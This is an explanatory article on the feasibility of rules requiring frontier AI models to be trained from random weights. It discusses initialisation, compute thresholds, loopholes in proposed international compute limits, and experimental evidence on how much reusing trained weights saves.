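# Requiring frontier AI models to be trained from scratch: feasibility and objections

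## What it means to train a model from scratch

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Training a model from scratch means starting with weights that no earlier training has shaped, normally random numbers. The alternative is to continue training from the weights of an existing model.

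A from-scratch rule would require every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, to start from random weights rather than the weights of an existing model. Capability built up in one training run could not pass through the weights into the next. Developers could still train very large models, but they would have to do all of the training each time.

### Weights and gradients

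*Automating Image Analysis by Annotating Landmarks with Deep Neural Networks* (Breslav, Hedrick and colleagues, 2017) explains the basics of neural networks for biologists, and its account also applies here. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A large language model has the same components, but far more of them. It outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

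Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's predictions are far from the right answers. For each weight, one can calculate how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these values is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

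The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm calculates the gradient efficiently by working from the last layer back to the first. A training run repeats the step many times, each time on a new batch of examples.

The procedure only moves weights from wherever they already are, so somebody has to supply the starting values.

### Why the start is random

Zero everywhere looks like the natural blank slate. It usually fails, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why.

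One input, x, feeds both neurons through the weights w₁ and w₂. Each neuron passes its weighted input through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. The network multiplies the two results by output weights v₁ and v₂ and adds the products to get its answer. In this example, x is 1, the correct answer is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

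With all four weights at zero, both neurons output 0.5 and the network answers 0, an error of −1. The gradient for an output weight is the error times that neuron's output. That is −0.5 for both, so v₁ and v₂ both rise to 0.05. The gradient for an input weight contains the output weight as a factor, and since that was zero, w₁ and w₂ stay put for now. On the second step the answer is 0.05 and the error −0.95. Both output weights go to 0.0975 and both input weights to about 0.0012. The weights are moving, but in lockstep. The two neurons compute the same thing, so they receive the same correction, so they go on computing the same thing. (With activation functions that equal zero at zero, such as tanh, none of the four weights would move at all.)

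If the input weights start at 0.3 and −0.2 instead, the neurons output 0.57 and 0.45. After one step the output weights are 0.057 and 0.045, and further training can give the two neurons different functions.

The University of Edinburgh's *Fitting and initializing neural networks* points out that a hidden layer of identical neurons can respond only to a single weighted sum of the inputs, however wide the layer is. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) noted that a network whose weights all start equal can never learn a task that needs unequal ones, and they solved this by starting with small random weights. The *Numerical Stability and Initialization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* tests this on a layer of 16 neurons. The largest difference between any two neurons' gradients was 0.00 when the weights started at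 the same value, and between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software, when they started at random values.

The random starting weights must also have the right spread. The same chapter describes a network with ten hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, trained to classify pictures of clothing into ten types. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrink the signal at every layer until nothing is left to learn from, and accuracy stays at 10%, the same as guessing. A standard deviation of 1 makes the numbers overflow. With a common recipe, which sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, accuracy reaches 85 to 87%. A from-scratch rule would require developers to discard only the learned weights, so they could still use such recipes and everything else they know about training.

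Randomness is the usual way to break the tie between neurons, but not the only one. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can also do it, though *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) found this unreliable because in several runs the neurons separated too slowly for training to recover in the time allowed. A more serious exception is *ZerO Initialization* (2021), in which Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar started image classifiers from a fixed pattern of zeros and ones and matched the best results from random starts. The pattern works because it is not uniform. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025), which proposes another fixed scheme, reports that no scheme without a random component is yet widely used.

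So "zero initialisation", as used in policy discussions, has to mean a random start, or at least an untrained one. The exceptions matter mainly for drafting. A law that required only "random weights" would forbid Zhao and colleagues' pattern, which takes nothing from any earlier model. It might also allow a trained model with a little random noise added to its weights, though that would preserve nearly all of the earlier training. A better test is whether the starting values depend in any way on a trained model.

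### Which stages of training inherit weights

Developers build a modern language model in stages. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage, usually uses very large amounts of text and other data, consists mostly of predicting the next token, and produces a base model. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's attempts is scored and the model is updated to favour whatever scored well.

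Continued pre-training is further broad training that starts from an existing model's weights, either the developer's own previous model or one that someone else has published. It is the clearest case of what a from-scratch rule would forbid.

Post-training also inherits weights, since it starts from the base model. A rule that forbade this would make it impossible to finish a model, so the rule has to treat pre-training and the post-training that follows as parts of training one model. It also has to allow restarts, because long runs break down and engineers resume them from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Both practices are compatible with training from scratch as long as the weights trace back to random weights within the same project.

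It is difficult to define where a training project ends. Suppose a developer gives last year's base model another six months of reinforcement learning and releases the result under a new name. The new model has, in the plain sense, inherited its weights. If the rule allows this without limit, much of the accumulation it is meant to stop can continue through post-training. Forbidding any further training after release would also forbid repairs, including safety repairs. A workable rule would need to specify how much additional training turns an old model into a new one, and any figure would probably be somewhat arbitrary.

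Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student may start from a copy of existing weights, or it may start from random weights and learn only from the teacher's outputs. In the second case, the student gains some of the teacher's ability without copying any weights.

The phrase "pre-training-free" is misleading because engineers use "pre-trained" in two ways. It can describe any model that has been through the pre-training stage, or a ready-made model that someone else has pre-trained. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that a developer can either pre-train a new model or adapt an existing pre-trained one. A from-scratch rule prohibits only the second option. A model that complies doesn't build on another model's pre-training, but it still goes through a full pre-training of its own, which its developer pays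 for.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

The usual measure of how much training a model has received is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula 6ND for training compute, N is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running a token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient on the way back takes about four more.

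PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an example from European Commission guidance, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 530,000 A100s for a week, and more in practice, because chips never run at full speed the whole time.

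A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden. The thresholds that governments have adopted trigger rules rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this is the amount of compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

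Regulators would prefer to measure a model's danger directly, but danger is hard to measure and usually becomes apparent late. Heim and Koessler describe the practical advantages of measuring training compute instead. More compute tends to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a high threshold exempts small firms, which cannot afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer inspection, not to determine on their own what precautions those models need.

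Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given result; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Post-training can also add capability out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, while post-training improvements can be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute. Their 1% figure predates the long reinforcement learning runs behind today's reasoning models, so the share is probably much higher now.

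Compute can also go uncounted when a run inherits weights, and this is the gap that a from-scratch rule addresses. In the formula 6ND, D counts only the tokens in the current run, so the result is the same whether the N weights began as random numbers or as a finished model that had already taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The result includes all the compute that went into the weights only if the run started from random weights, and otherwise it can be far too low.

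### Three strengths of the rule

"No inherited weights" sounds like a single requirement. It can mean at least three, of increasing severity.

The mildest version, a main-network rule, covers only the large central network that does most of the model's computation. Many current models also contain encoders, smaller networks that turn images or sound into numbers the main network can use. Developers often use encoders that are already trained, and a main-network rule would allow this. The allowance seems harmless while encoders stay small and do little beyond perception, but its effect depends on how the rule defines an encoder. A developer could attach a large trained language model, call it a text encoder, and so bring in much of what the rule was meant to exclude.

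A whole-model rule requires every component, including image and audio encoders, to start from random weights. This costs more because the developer must rebuild parts that may have little bearing on how dangerous the model is. The rule also doesn't cover models that help with training but don't become part of the product. For example, reward models score answers during reinforcement learning, and those scores shape the new model.

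The strictest version, a clean-data rule, also prohibits training data that comes from earlier models. This excludes distillation, synthetic text and, on a strict reading, scores from a reward model. A student model that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher model's answers would therefore break a clean-data rule, even though it satisfies a whole-model rule. Anyone who trains on the recent web may be unable to comply fully, because it contains a lot of unlabeled text written by language models.

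No known law imposes any of the three on frontier models for safety reasons. The closest examples are a South Korean contest for state-backed models, which required training from scratch to promote national independence, and a 2023 proposal by David "davidad" Dalrymple, which exempts clean-start runs from further compute accounting.

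## How a compute limit can be passed by training in several runs

The best argument for a from-scratch rule is that it prevents developers from exceeding a limit on training compute by training in several runs. Suppose the limit applies to each run separately and developers may reuse weights. A developer can then stop just below the limit, save the weights and start another run from them. Each run is legal, but the finished model can have received any amount of training. If every run must start from random weights, no model can receive more training than the limit allows for a single run.

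### Five runs of 9×10²³ FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Suppose a developer under that limit wants to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, this takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.5 times the limit. The developer could instead divide the data into five portions of 3 trillion tokens and train the model on one portion at a time. Each run would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, 10% below the limit.

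| Run | Compute of this run (FLOP) | Total behind the weights if each run continues from the last | Total if each run starts from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 9 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 9 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 9 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |

The five runs can produce the same model as one long run. Each step of gradient descent starts from the current weights, so it makes no difference whether the developer officially ended one run and began another just before that step. The step usually also depends on averages of recent gradients and a learning rate schedule, but the developer can save these along with the weights.

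In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare training in several runs to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. They consider it the most straightforward way to split up training because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change. However, they think cloud providers could probably detect it.

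A total of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP was close to the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose their limit to keep new models below that level, but a developer could reach it with five legal runs.

Under a from-scratch rule, the same five runs would produce five separate models, each trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer would spend as much money as before without passing the limit, although it could still train one model on the outputs of another.

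A model's total training compute can exceed the limit even if its developer doesn't intend to evade it. If a company improves its model once a year, starting from last year's weights and staying just under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP each time, the model will have been trained with nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in total after ten years, because the limit applies to each update separately.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a variant in which the model grows between runs. The developer trains a small model below the limit, adds untrained parts and trains only those, again below the limit. The two runs together may exceed it. A from-scratch rule would forbid the second run because it builds on the small model. The paper also gives a comparison in which grown models performed as well as models trained from scratch while using about half the compute. A from-scratch rule would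 not necessarily eliminate that saving, because a developer could train the small model and enlarge it within a single project.

To cap the total compute used to train a model, the limit has to count every operation between the random initial weights and the finished model. A from-scratch rule has to allow post-training, so if post-training compute doesn't count towards the limit, a developer can exceed it by labelling further training as post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend measuring only pre-training compute, which may suit a threshold that selects models for inspection but would leave this gap in a hard limit.

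A developer can also split a training run across several cloud accounts that work at the same time and regularly exchange updates. All of them can start from the same random weights, so the developer uses no previously trained weights and breaks only the compute limit. A from-scratch rule therefore doesn't help a regulator prevent this kind of splitting.

### Dalrymple's proposal

Dalrymple's 2023 proposal, *Compute Thresholds*, adds up the compute used in successive runs and counts the total toward the limit. It is meant to prevent a "lab leak", meaning an accident during training, before the developer releases the model.

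Dalrymple measures the size of a run's compute graph, the network of calculations that leads to its result, and sets two thresholds. Above the Frontier threshold, inspectors must oversee the run while it is under way. Above the Horizon threshold, the run is prohibited by default. The proposal gives no figure for either.

The inspectors would work for a state or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget. They could pause the run if the model seemed to be becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. Dalrymple acknowledges that most of the standards for those precautions had not yet been written.

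A run above the Horizon threshold could go ahead only if a supermajority of an international board of experts found the case for its safety convincing and every party to the rules agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, on a fixed schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. The board could vote to lower the thresholds when someone discovered a way to train with less compute.

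The count includes every computation in a run's history back to before September 2021. If a developer fine-tunes a base model, the compute used to produce that model counts, as does the compute used to produce any model that may have generated some of the training data. The compute used to produce the ancestors of those models also counts.

A reply below the proposal explains this with an example. Run X produces a foundation model, run Y fine-tunes that model, and run Z fine-tunes the result of Y. If all three take place after September 2021, the compute of X and Y counts towards the limit on Z. If X took 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Y and Z took 2 × 10²³ each, Z would count as 1.1 × 10²⁴. It would then need special permission under the Horizon threshold of 10²⁴, although its own compute is only a fifth of that. In the earlier example of five runs, the developer would have to stop after the first, since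 the second would count as 1.8 × 10²⁴.

Dalrymple also defines a unit for counting compute, the "standard FLOP", which adjusts for numerical precision. Chips can multiply numbers faster at lower precision. One multiplication counts as 0.7 standard FLOP in a 4-bit format, 1 in an 8-bit format and 1.2 in a 16-bit format. A run with 8 × 10²³ multiplications would therefore count as 8 × 10²³ standard FLOP in 8-bit and 9.6 × 10²³ in 16-bit. These weightings are negotiable, and Dalrymple suggests basing them on training runs that differ only in their number format.

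The proposal has a safe harbour that would exempt some developers from most of this accounting. To qualify, a run may start only from random numbers drawn from a bell curve ("random Gaussians") and from byte sequences that provably existed before September 2021, joined in random order. The random numbers would normally be the starting weights, and the bytes would be training data, such as old books and web pages. The random order presumably stops developers from using a newer model to put the data in a helpful order. Dalrymple doesn't explain the choice of date, but capable language models had written very little of the text that existed by then.

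The safe harbour only exempts developers from accounting for inputs and doesn't forbid them to reuse weights. With the Horizon threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could take a base model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP and train it for another 3 × 10²³. The total of 7 × 10²³ is below the threshold, so the run would be legal, perhaps with inspectors present, whereas a from-scratch rule would forbid it. The exemption also doesn't cover the run's own compute, so a run that starts from scratch and exceeds the Horizon threshold still needs special permission.

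Read literally, the safe harbour even allows some inherited weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. A file of weights is a sequence of bytes, so a developer could argue that the GPT-2 file qualifies, at least if the random ordering left it intact.

In another respect, the safe harbour is stricter than most versions of a from-scratch rule. A run that starts from random weights but uses web pages from 2025 doesn't qualify, because language models may have written some of those pages. The safe harbour is therefore similar to a clean-data rule. A model trained only on material from before September 2021 would also have no information about the last five years. Few commercial developers would accept that today, so most would have to do the full accounting. Dalrymple leaves verification of their figures to future work.

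### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in November 2025 that sets separate limits on new training and on changes to existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ beforehand, give officials access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

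The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's companion piece, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, confirms that people could keep using older models above the limit and post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP.

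DeepSeek-R1 would therefore remain in use with four times as much training as a new model could have. Any larger model trained before the agreement took effect would also remain in use. Dalrymple's proposal would be harsher, because it would count all of a model's earlier training along with each new run. Even a brief fine-tuning run on DeepSeek-R1 would count as more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The agreement's definitions determine whether it would stop the five-run method. It defines pre-training as the run that "initially" optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task or field, and post-training as any later training run. The second run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP starts from a model that has already been through its initial run, so it is most naturally classed as post-training, and it is nine times the limit for post-training. The developer could object that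 more training on general text is still pre-training, since nobody has adapted the model to anything yet. The word "initially" makes this a weak argument, but a final text should settle the point.

The developer could instead train in smaller steps, following a first run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP with 36 rounds of 10²³ FLOP each, for a total of 4.5 × 10²⁴. The agreement bans any post-training run that exceeds 10²³ FLOP, but no article requires successive rounds to be counted together. If each round counts separately, all 36 are within the numerical limits. If they count together, the developer may do only one, reaching a total of 10²⁴ FLOP.

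Whether training rounds count together also matters for older models. Ten rounds of 10²³ FLOP each would take DeepSeek-R1 from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding as much training as the agreement allows for an entire new model. If the rounds count together, the total can't go above about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The commentary suggests that its authors intended a combined limit. They want to prevent large modifications to older models, and ten full rounds would be a large modification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also describes the allowance as post-training these models "up to" the threshold, which sounds like a total for each model. However, the articles set the limit for each run, and a country that wanted to exploit the gap would cite the articles.

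Other parts of the agreement would make the gap hard to use. Inspectors could refuse to approve a second or third round. The agreement also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its thresholds, though that clause doesn't cover how to count ordinary training rounds.

Rounds below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and slightly more than 360 of them would supply the missing 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The controls on chips would slow this down, because nobody may have a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so 360 rounds on one such cluster would take about seven years.

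A simpler solution would be to state that the limit covers all post-training a model receives after the agreement takes effect. A from-scratch rule would not remove the need for such a clause, because the rule allows post-training within a project.

### Why the rule needs a compute limit

A from-scratch rule limits compute only if there is also a compute limit on each run. Without one, the developer in the first example could comply by training on all 15 trillion tokens in one run from random weights. A run of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP would also comply, if the developer could pay for it.

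Without a limit, the rule might not even slow developers down much while they are scaling up quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each with four times the compute of the last. All the earlier runs together then amount to

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

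of the newest run. Even if the developer had carried the weights forward every year, and none of the earlier training had lost its value, the model would have only a third more compute behind it than one trained from scratch. The developer could make up the difference by making the new run a third larger. At that rate of growth, this would mean waiting about two and a half months.

Under a fixed limit, the runs can't keep growing, so the earlier ones make up a much larger share of the total compute. After ten runs of equal size, a model that has inherited its weights every time has been trained with ten times as much compute as a model trained from scratch in one such run.

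Even together, a compute limit and a from-scratch rule would restrict only compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The agreement they propose therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

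## How developers reuse trained weights and what it saves

The loss to developers from a from-scratch rule depends on how useful their earlier training still is. The calculations so far assumed that inherited training keeps its full value. Experiments suggest that this is roughly true when a developer continues to train the same model on fresh general text, but less true when the developer enlarges the model or when the old model had already been trained for a very long time.

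A developer who already has a trained model can often match the results of full retraining with half the new compute or less. Much of that saving disappears if the compute used to train the old model is also counted.

### Ways to reuse weights

The simplest way to reuse trained weights is to post-train the same base model more than once. A company pre-trains a base model, turns one copy into a chat assistant, and later trains another copy at length with reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model. It pays for post-training each time but for pre-training only once.

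Continued pre-training also keeps the network's size and layout. Developers usually turn to it when newer or better data becomes available.

A developer can also enlarge a trained network. Stacking places copies of the trained layers on top of the originals, so a 12-layer model starts its next stage of training with 24 layers. Width expansion adds neurons to each layer and can leave the network's outputs unchanged at first. To do this, the developer copies a neuron and divides its output weight between the original and the copy, so that together they contribute what the original did alone. An equal division would keep the two neurons identical during training, but an uneven division or a little random noise prevents this.

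Another kind of enlargement turns a dense model, in which every weight works on every token, into a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, describe how this "upcycling" works:

1. In each layer, the developer makes several copies of the feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's weights. The copies become the experts.
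2. The developer copies the rest of the network unchanged.
3. The developer adds a small router with random weights, which chooses the experts for each token and blends their outputs.

All the experts start out identical, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one whichever experts the router picks. During further training, the experts receive different tokens and gradually diverge. With eight experts, two of them active for each token, the new model has about 6.25 times as many weights as the old one but uses only 1.75 times as many per token.

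Developers prune a model to make it smaller, removing the layers, neurons or single weights that seem to matter least and then training the remainder to recover lost performance. DistilBERT, an early model made in a similar way, started with every second layer of the language model BERT and was then trained on BERT's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to the research institute Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Distillation contributed as much to that result as the inherited layers did.

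### How much data earlier training replaces

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early measure of how much training data reusing weights can save. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some starting from random weights and others from weights already trained on ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they calculated how much additional Python code a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

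When Python data was scarce, a simple formula described the results:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. For models pre-trained on text, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 140 million characters. By this estimate, the model predicts Python as if it had been trained on over 400 times as much of it. The measured value was nearer 1,000 times, so the fit is rough. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by only half, and the estimated ratio drops to about 70.

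The ratios are large because the amounts of Python are small. 140 million characters is less than 1% of the 22 billion in the full Python dataset. Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and estimated that training on text would be equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python, before any fine-tuning. This kind of reuse helps someone who has little data for a special task, but it would matter much less to a frontier developer with trillions of tokens. However, training presumably transfers far better between collections of general text than from text to code.

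The measure also leaves out pre-training compute, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model but not for a regulator who wants to know the total compute used.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pre-training tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but G remains. G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, represents what the model can learn only from the target data, however long its pre-training has been.

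### Continuing a model compared with retraining it

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared continuing to train a model on new data with retraining it from scratch. They trained models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection from 2020, and then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection of similar kinds of text. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes from random weights on all 600 billion tokens.

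Resuming the old run doesn't work well because, by the end of an ordinary training run, the learning rate is so low that the weights barely move. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate to its earlier peak and let it fall again. This helped the model learn the new data but made it forget some of the old, so they also replaced 5% of the new data with text from the Pile, a technique called replay.

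The table gives the results for the larger model. Lower losses are better.

| Training (10 billion parameters) | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then 300 billion of SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| The same, with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| All 600 billion tokens from random weights | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama from random weights | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.07 |

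With replay, the continued model came within 0.02 of the retrained one on average. The update took 300 billion tokens and retraining took 600 billion, so a developer who already had the old model would save half the compute.

Ibrahim and colleagues also continued training the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German. Without replay, its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, a sign of severe forgetting. With 25% replay, it had the same average loss as the retrained model, 1.75, and the update used 40% as many tokens as retraining.

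In both cases, the old model and its update together used exactly as many tokens as retraining. Continuing to train the old model saves compute because the developer doesn't repeat earlier training, not because training in two stages is more efficient, so the saving grows with the number of updates. Suppose a developer adds 300 billion tokens of data each year for five years. Continuing the same model takes 1.5 trillion tokens of training. Retraining on all the data every year takes 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 billion tokens, or 4.5 trillion in total, which is three times as much.

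Under a fixed limit on each run, a developer could not retrain on everything, so the last row of the table is more relevant. Suppose the limit were 300 billion tokens per run. A developer who could inherit weights would get a model with an average loss of 1.89, while one who had to start afresh on SlimPajama would get a model with a loss of 2.07. Part of this difference comes from the choice of data, since a fresh model trained on a mixture of both collections would do better on the Pile. On SlimPajama alone the gap is 0.05, and even the fresh run on 600 billion tokens closed only part of it.

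The continued runs also discarded the first-stage running averages kept by the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Published models often come without these averages, so the method should work on another developer's open weights as well as on a developer's own.

These experiments are limited in scale, since a model with 10 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens is far smaller than today's frontier models. The losses are precise, but the scores on practical tasks were too noisy to distinguish the models. Results were also poor when Ibrahim and colleagues fed the model one type of text at a time, such as all the books and then all the code. They advise developers to update a general model on a mixture.

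### Enlarging an old model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* collects estimates from earlier studies that enlarging a trained model saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The highest estimate is for an image classifier, and the estimate for a mid-sized version of GPT-2 is 22.5%. All of these models were very small by present standards.

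Later work on longer training is less encouraging. Liew and colleagues trained dense models with up to a billion parameters, turned them into mixtures of experts, and compared these with mixtures of experts trained from random weights. They found that the loss of an upcycled model follows

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model and D₂ the number used after the conversion. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. Liew and colleagues suggest that the experts are copies of a block that is already close to its best state, which makes it hard for them to specialise.

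Their fitted values show that a mixture of experts started from random weights catches up with one started from a dense model because it gains more from additional data. Ten times as many training tokens cut the part of its loss that depends on data by about 31%, compared with about 14% when the starting point is a dense model trained on 4 billion tokens.

For a model with eight experts made from a dense model with a billion parameters, reusing the dense weights stops helping at about 4 billion tokens. At that point, 4 billion tokens of dense training followed by 4 billion after the conversion give the same result as 4 billion from random weights. With longer training, starting from random weights gives a better result. The break-even point comes earlier for larger models.

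The formula comes from small models, so applying it to frontier models, which developers now train on trillions of tokens, is a large extrapolation. Taken literally, it would make upcycling pointless at that scale. Other researchers have reached different results. Liew and colleagues cite one group that found an advantage for upcycling until the additional training reached 120% of the dense model's original training, and another that found training from scratch caught up before 100%. They think differences in model size and in the length of the dense training explain the disagreement.

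They also found that, with a fixed compute budget and no trained model to start from, training the final model directly was better than training a dense one first and converting it.

*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) is more favourable to reuse. It describes enlarging a fully trained mixture-of-experts model by adding either layers or experts. When the total compute included the old model's training, the enlarged model matched or slightly beat a large model trained from scratch. Most of the benefit still goes to a developer who has already paid for the old model.

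Growing a model during a single training run seems to save compute, even when all the compute in the run is counted. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) starts with a model that has no hidden layers or only one, and adds the rest after 80% of the training steps, so only the last fifth of the run needs the compute of a full-size model. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) also makes a model deeper partway through training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so it makes sense to add the extra depth later.

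At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute as Chen and colleagues' growing model to reach the same loss. The factor was 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵, an extrapolation across almost four orders of magnitude. They report that their model matched a version of GPT-3 with about one-twentieth of the compute. Most of that reduction must come from other improvements since 2020, because growth accounts for a factor of only 1.8.

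Both methods start from random weights and finish in the same run, so a from-scratch rule would still allow them.

### When earlier training gets in the way

Inherited weights can also be worse than random ones. Ash and Adams reported in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020) that networks trained further from earlier weights could fit their training data as well as networks started from random weights, yet make worse predictions on new examples. This is one form of a broader problem that researchers call "loss of plasticity," in which a network becomes less able to learn after long training.

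Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest models, which had about a million parameters. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, these models did better if they started from random weights than if they had first been trained on text. The pre-trained models did not catch up even with many times more data than they should have needed. The researchers called this "ossification", but they had not tuned their settings for fine-tuning and thought large models might behave differently.

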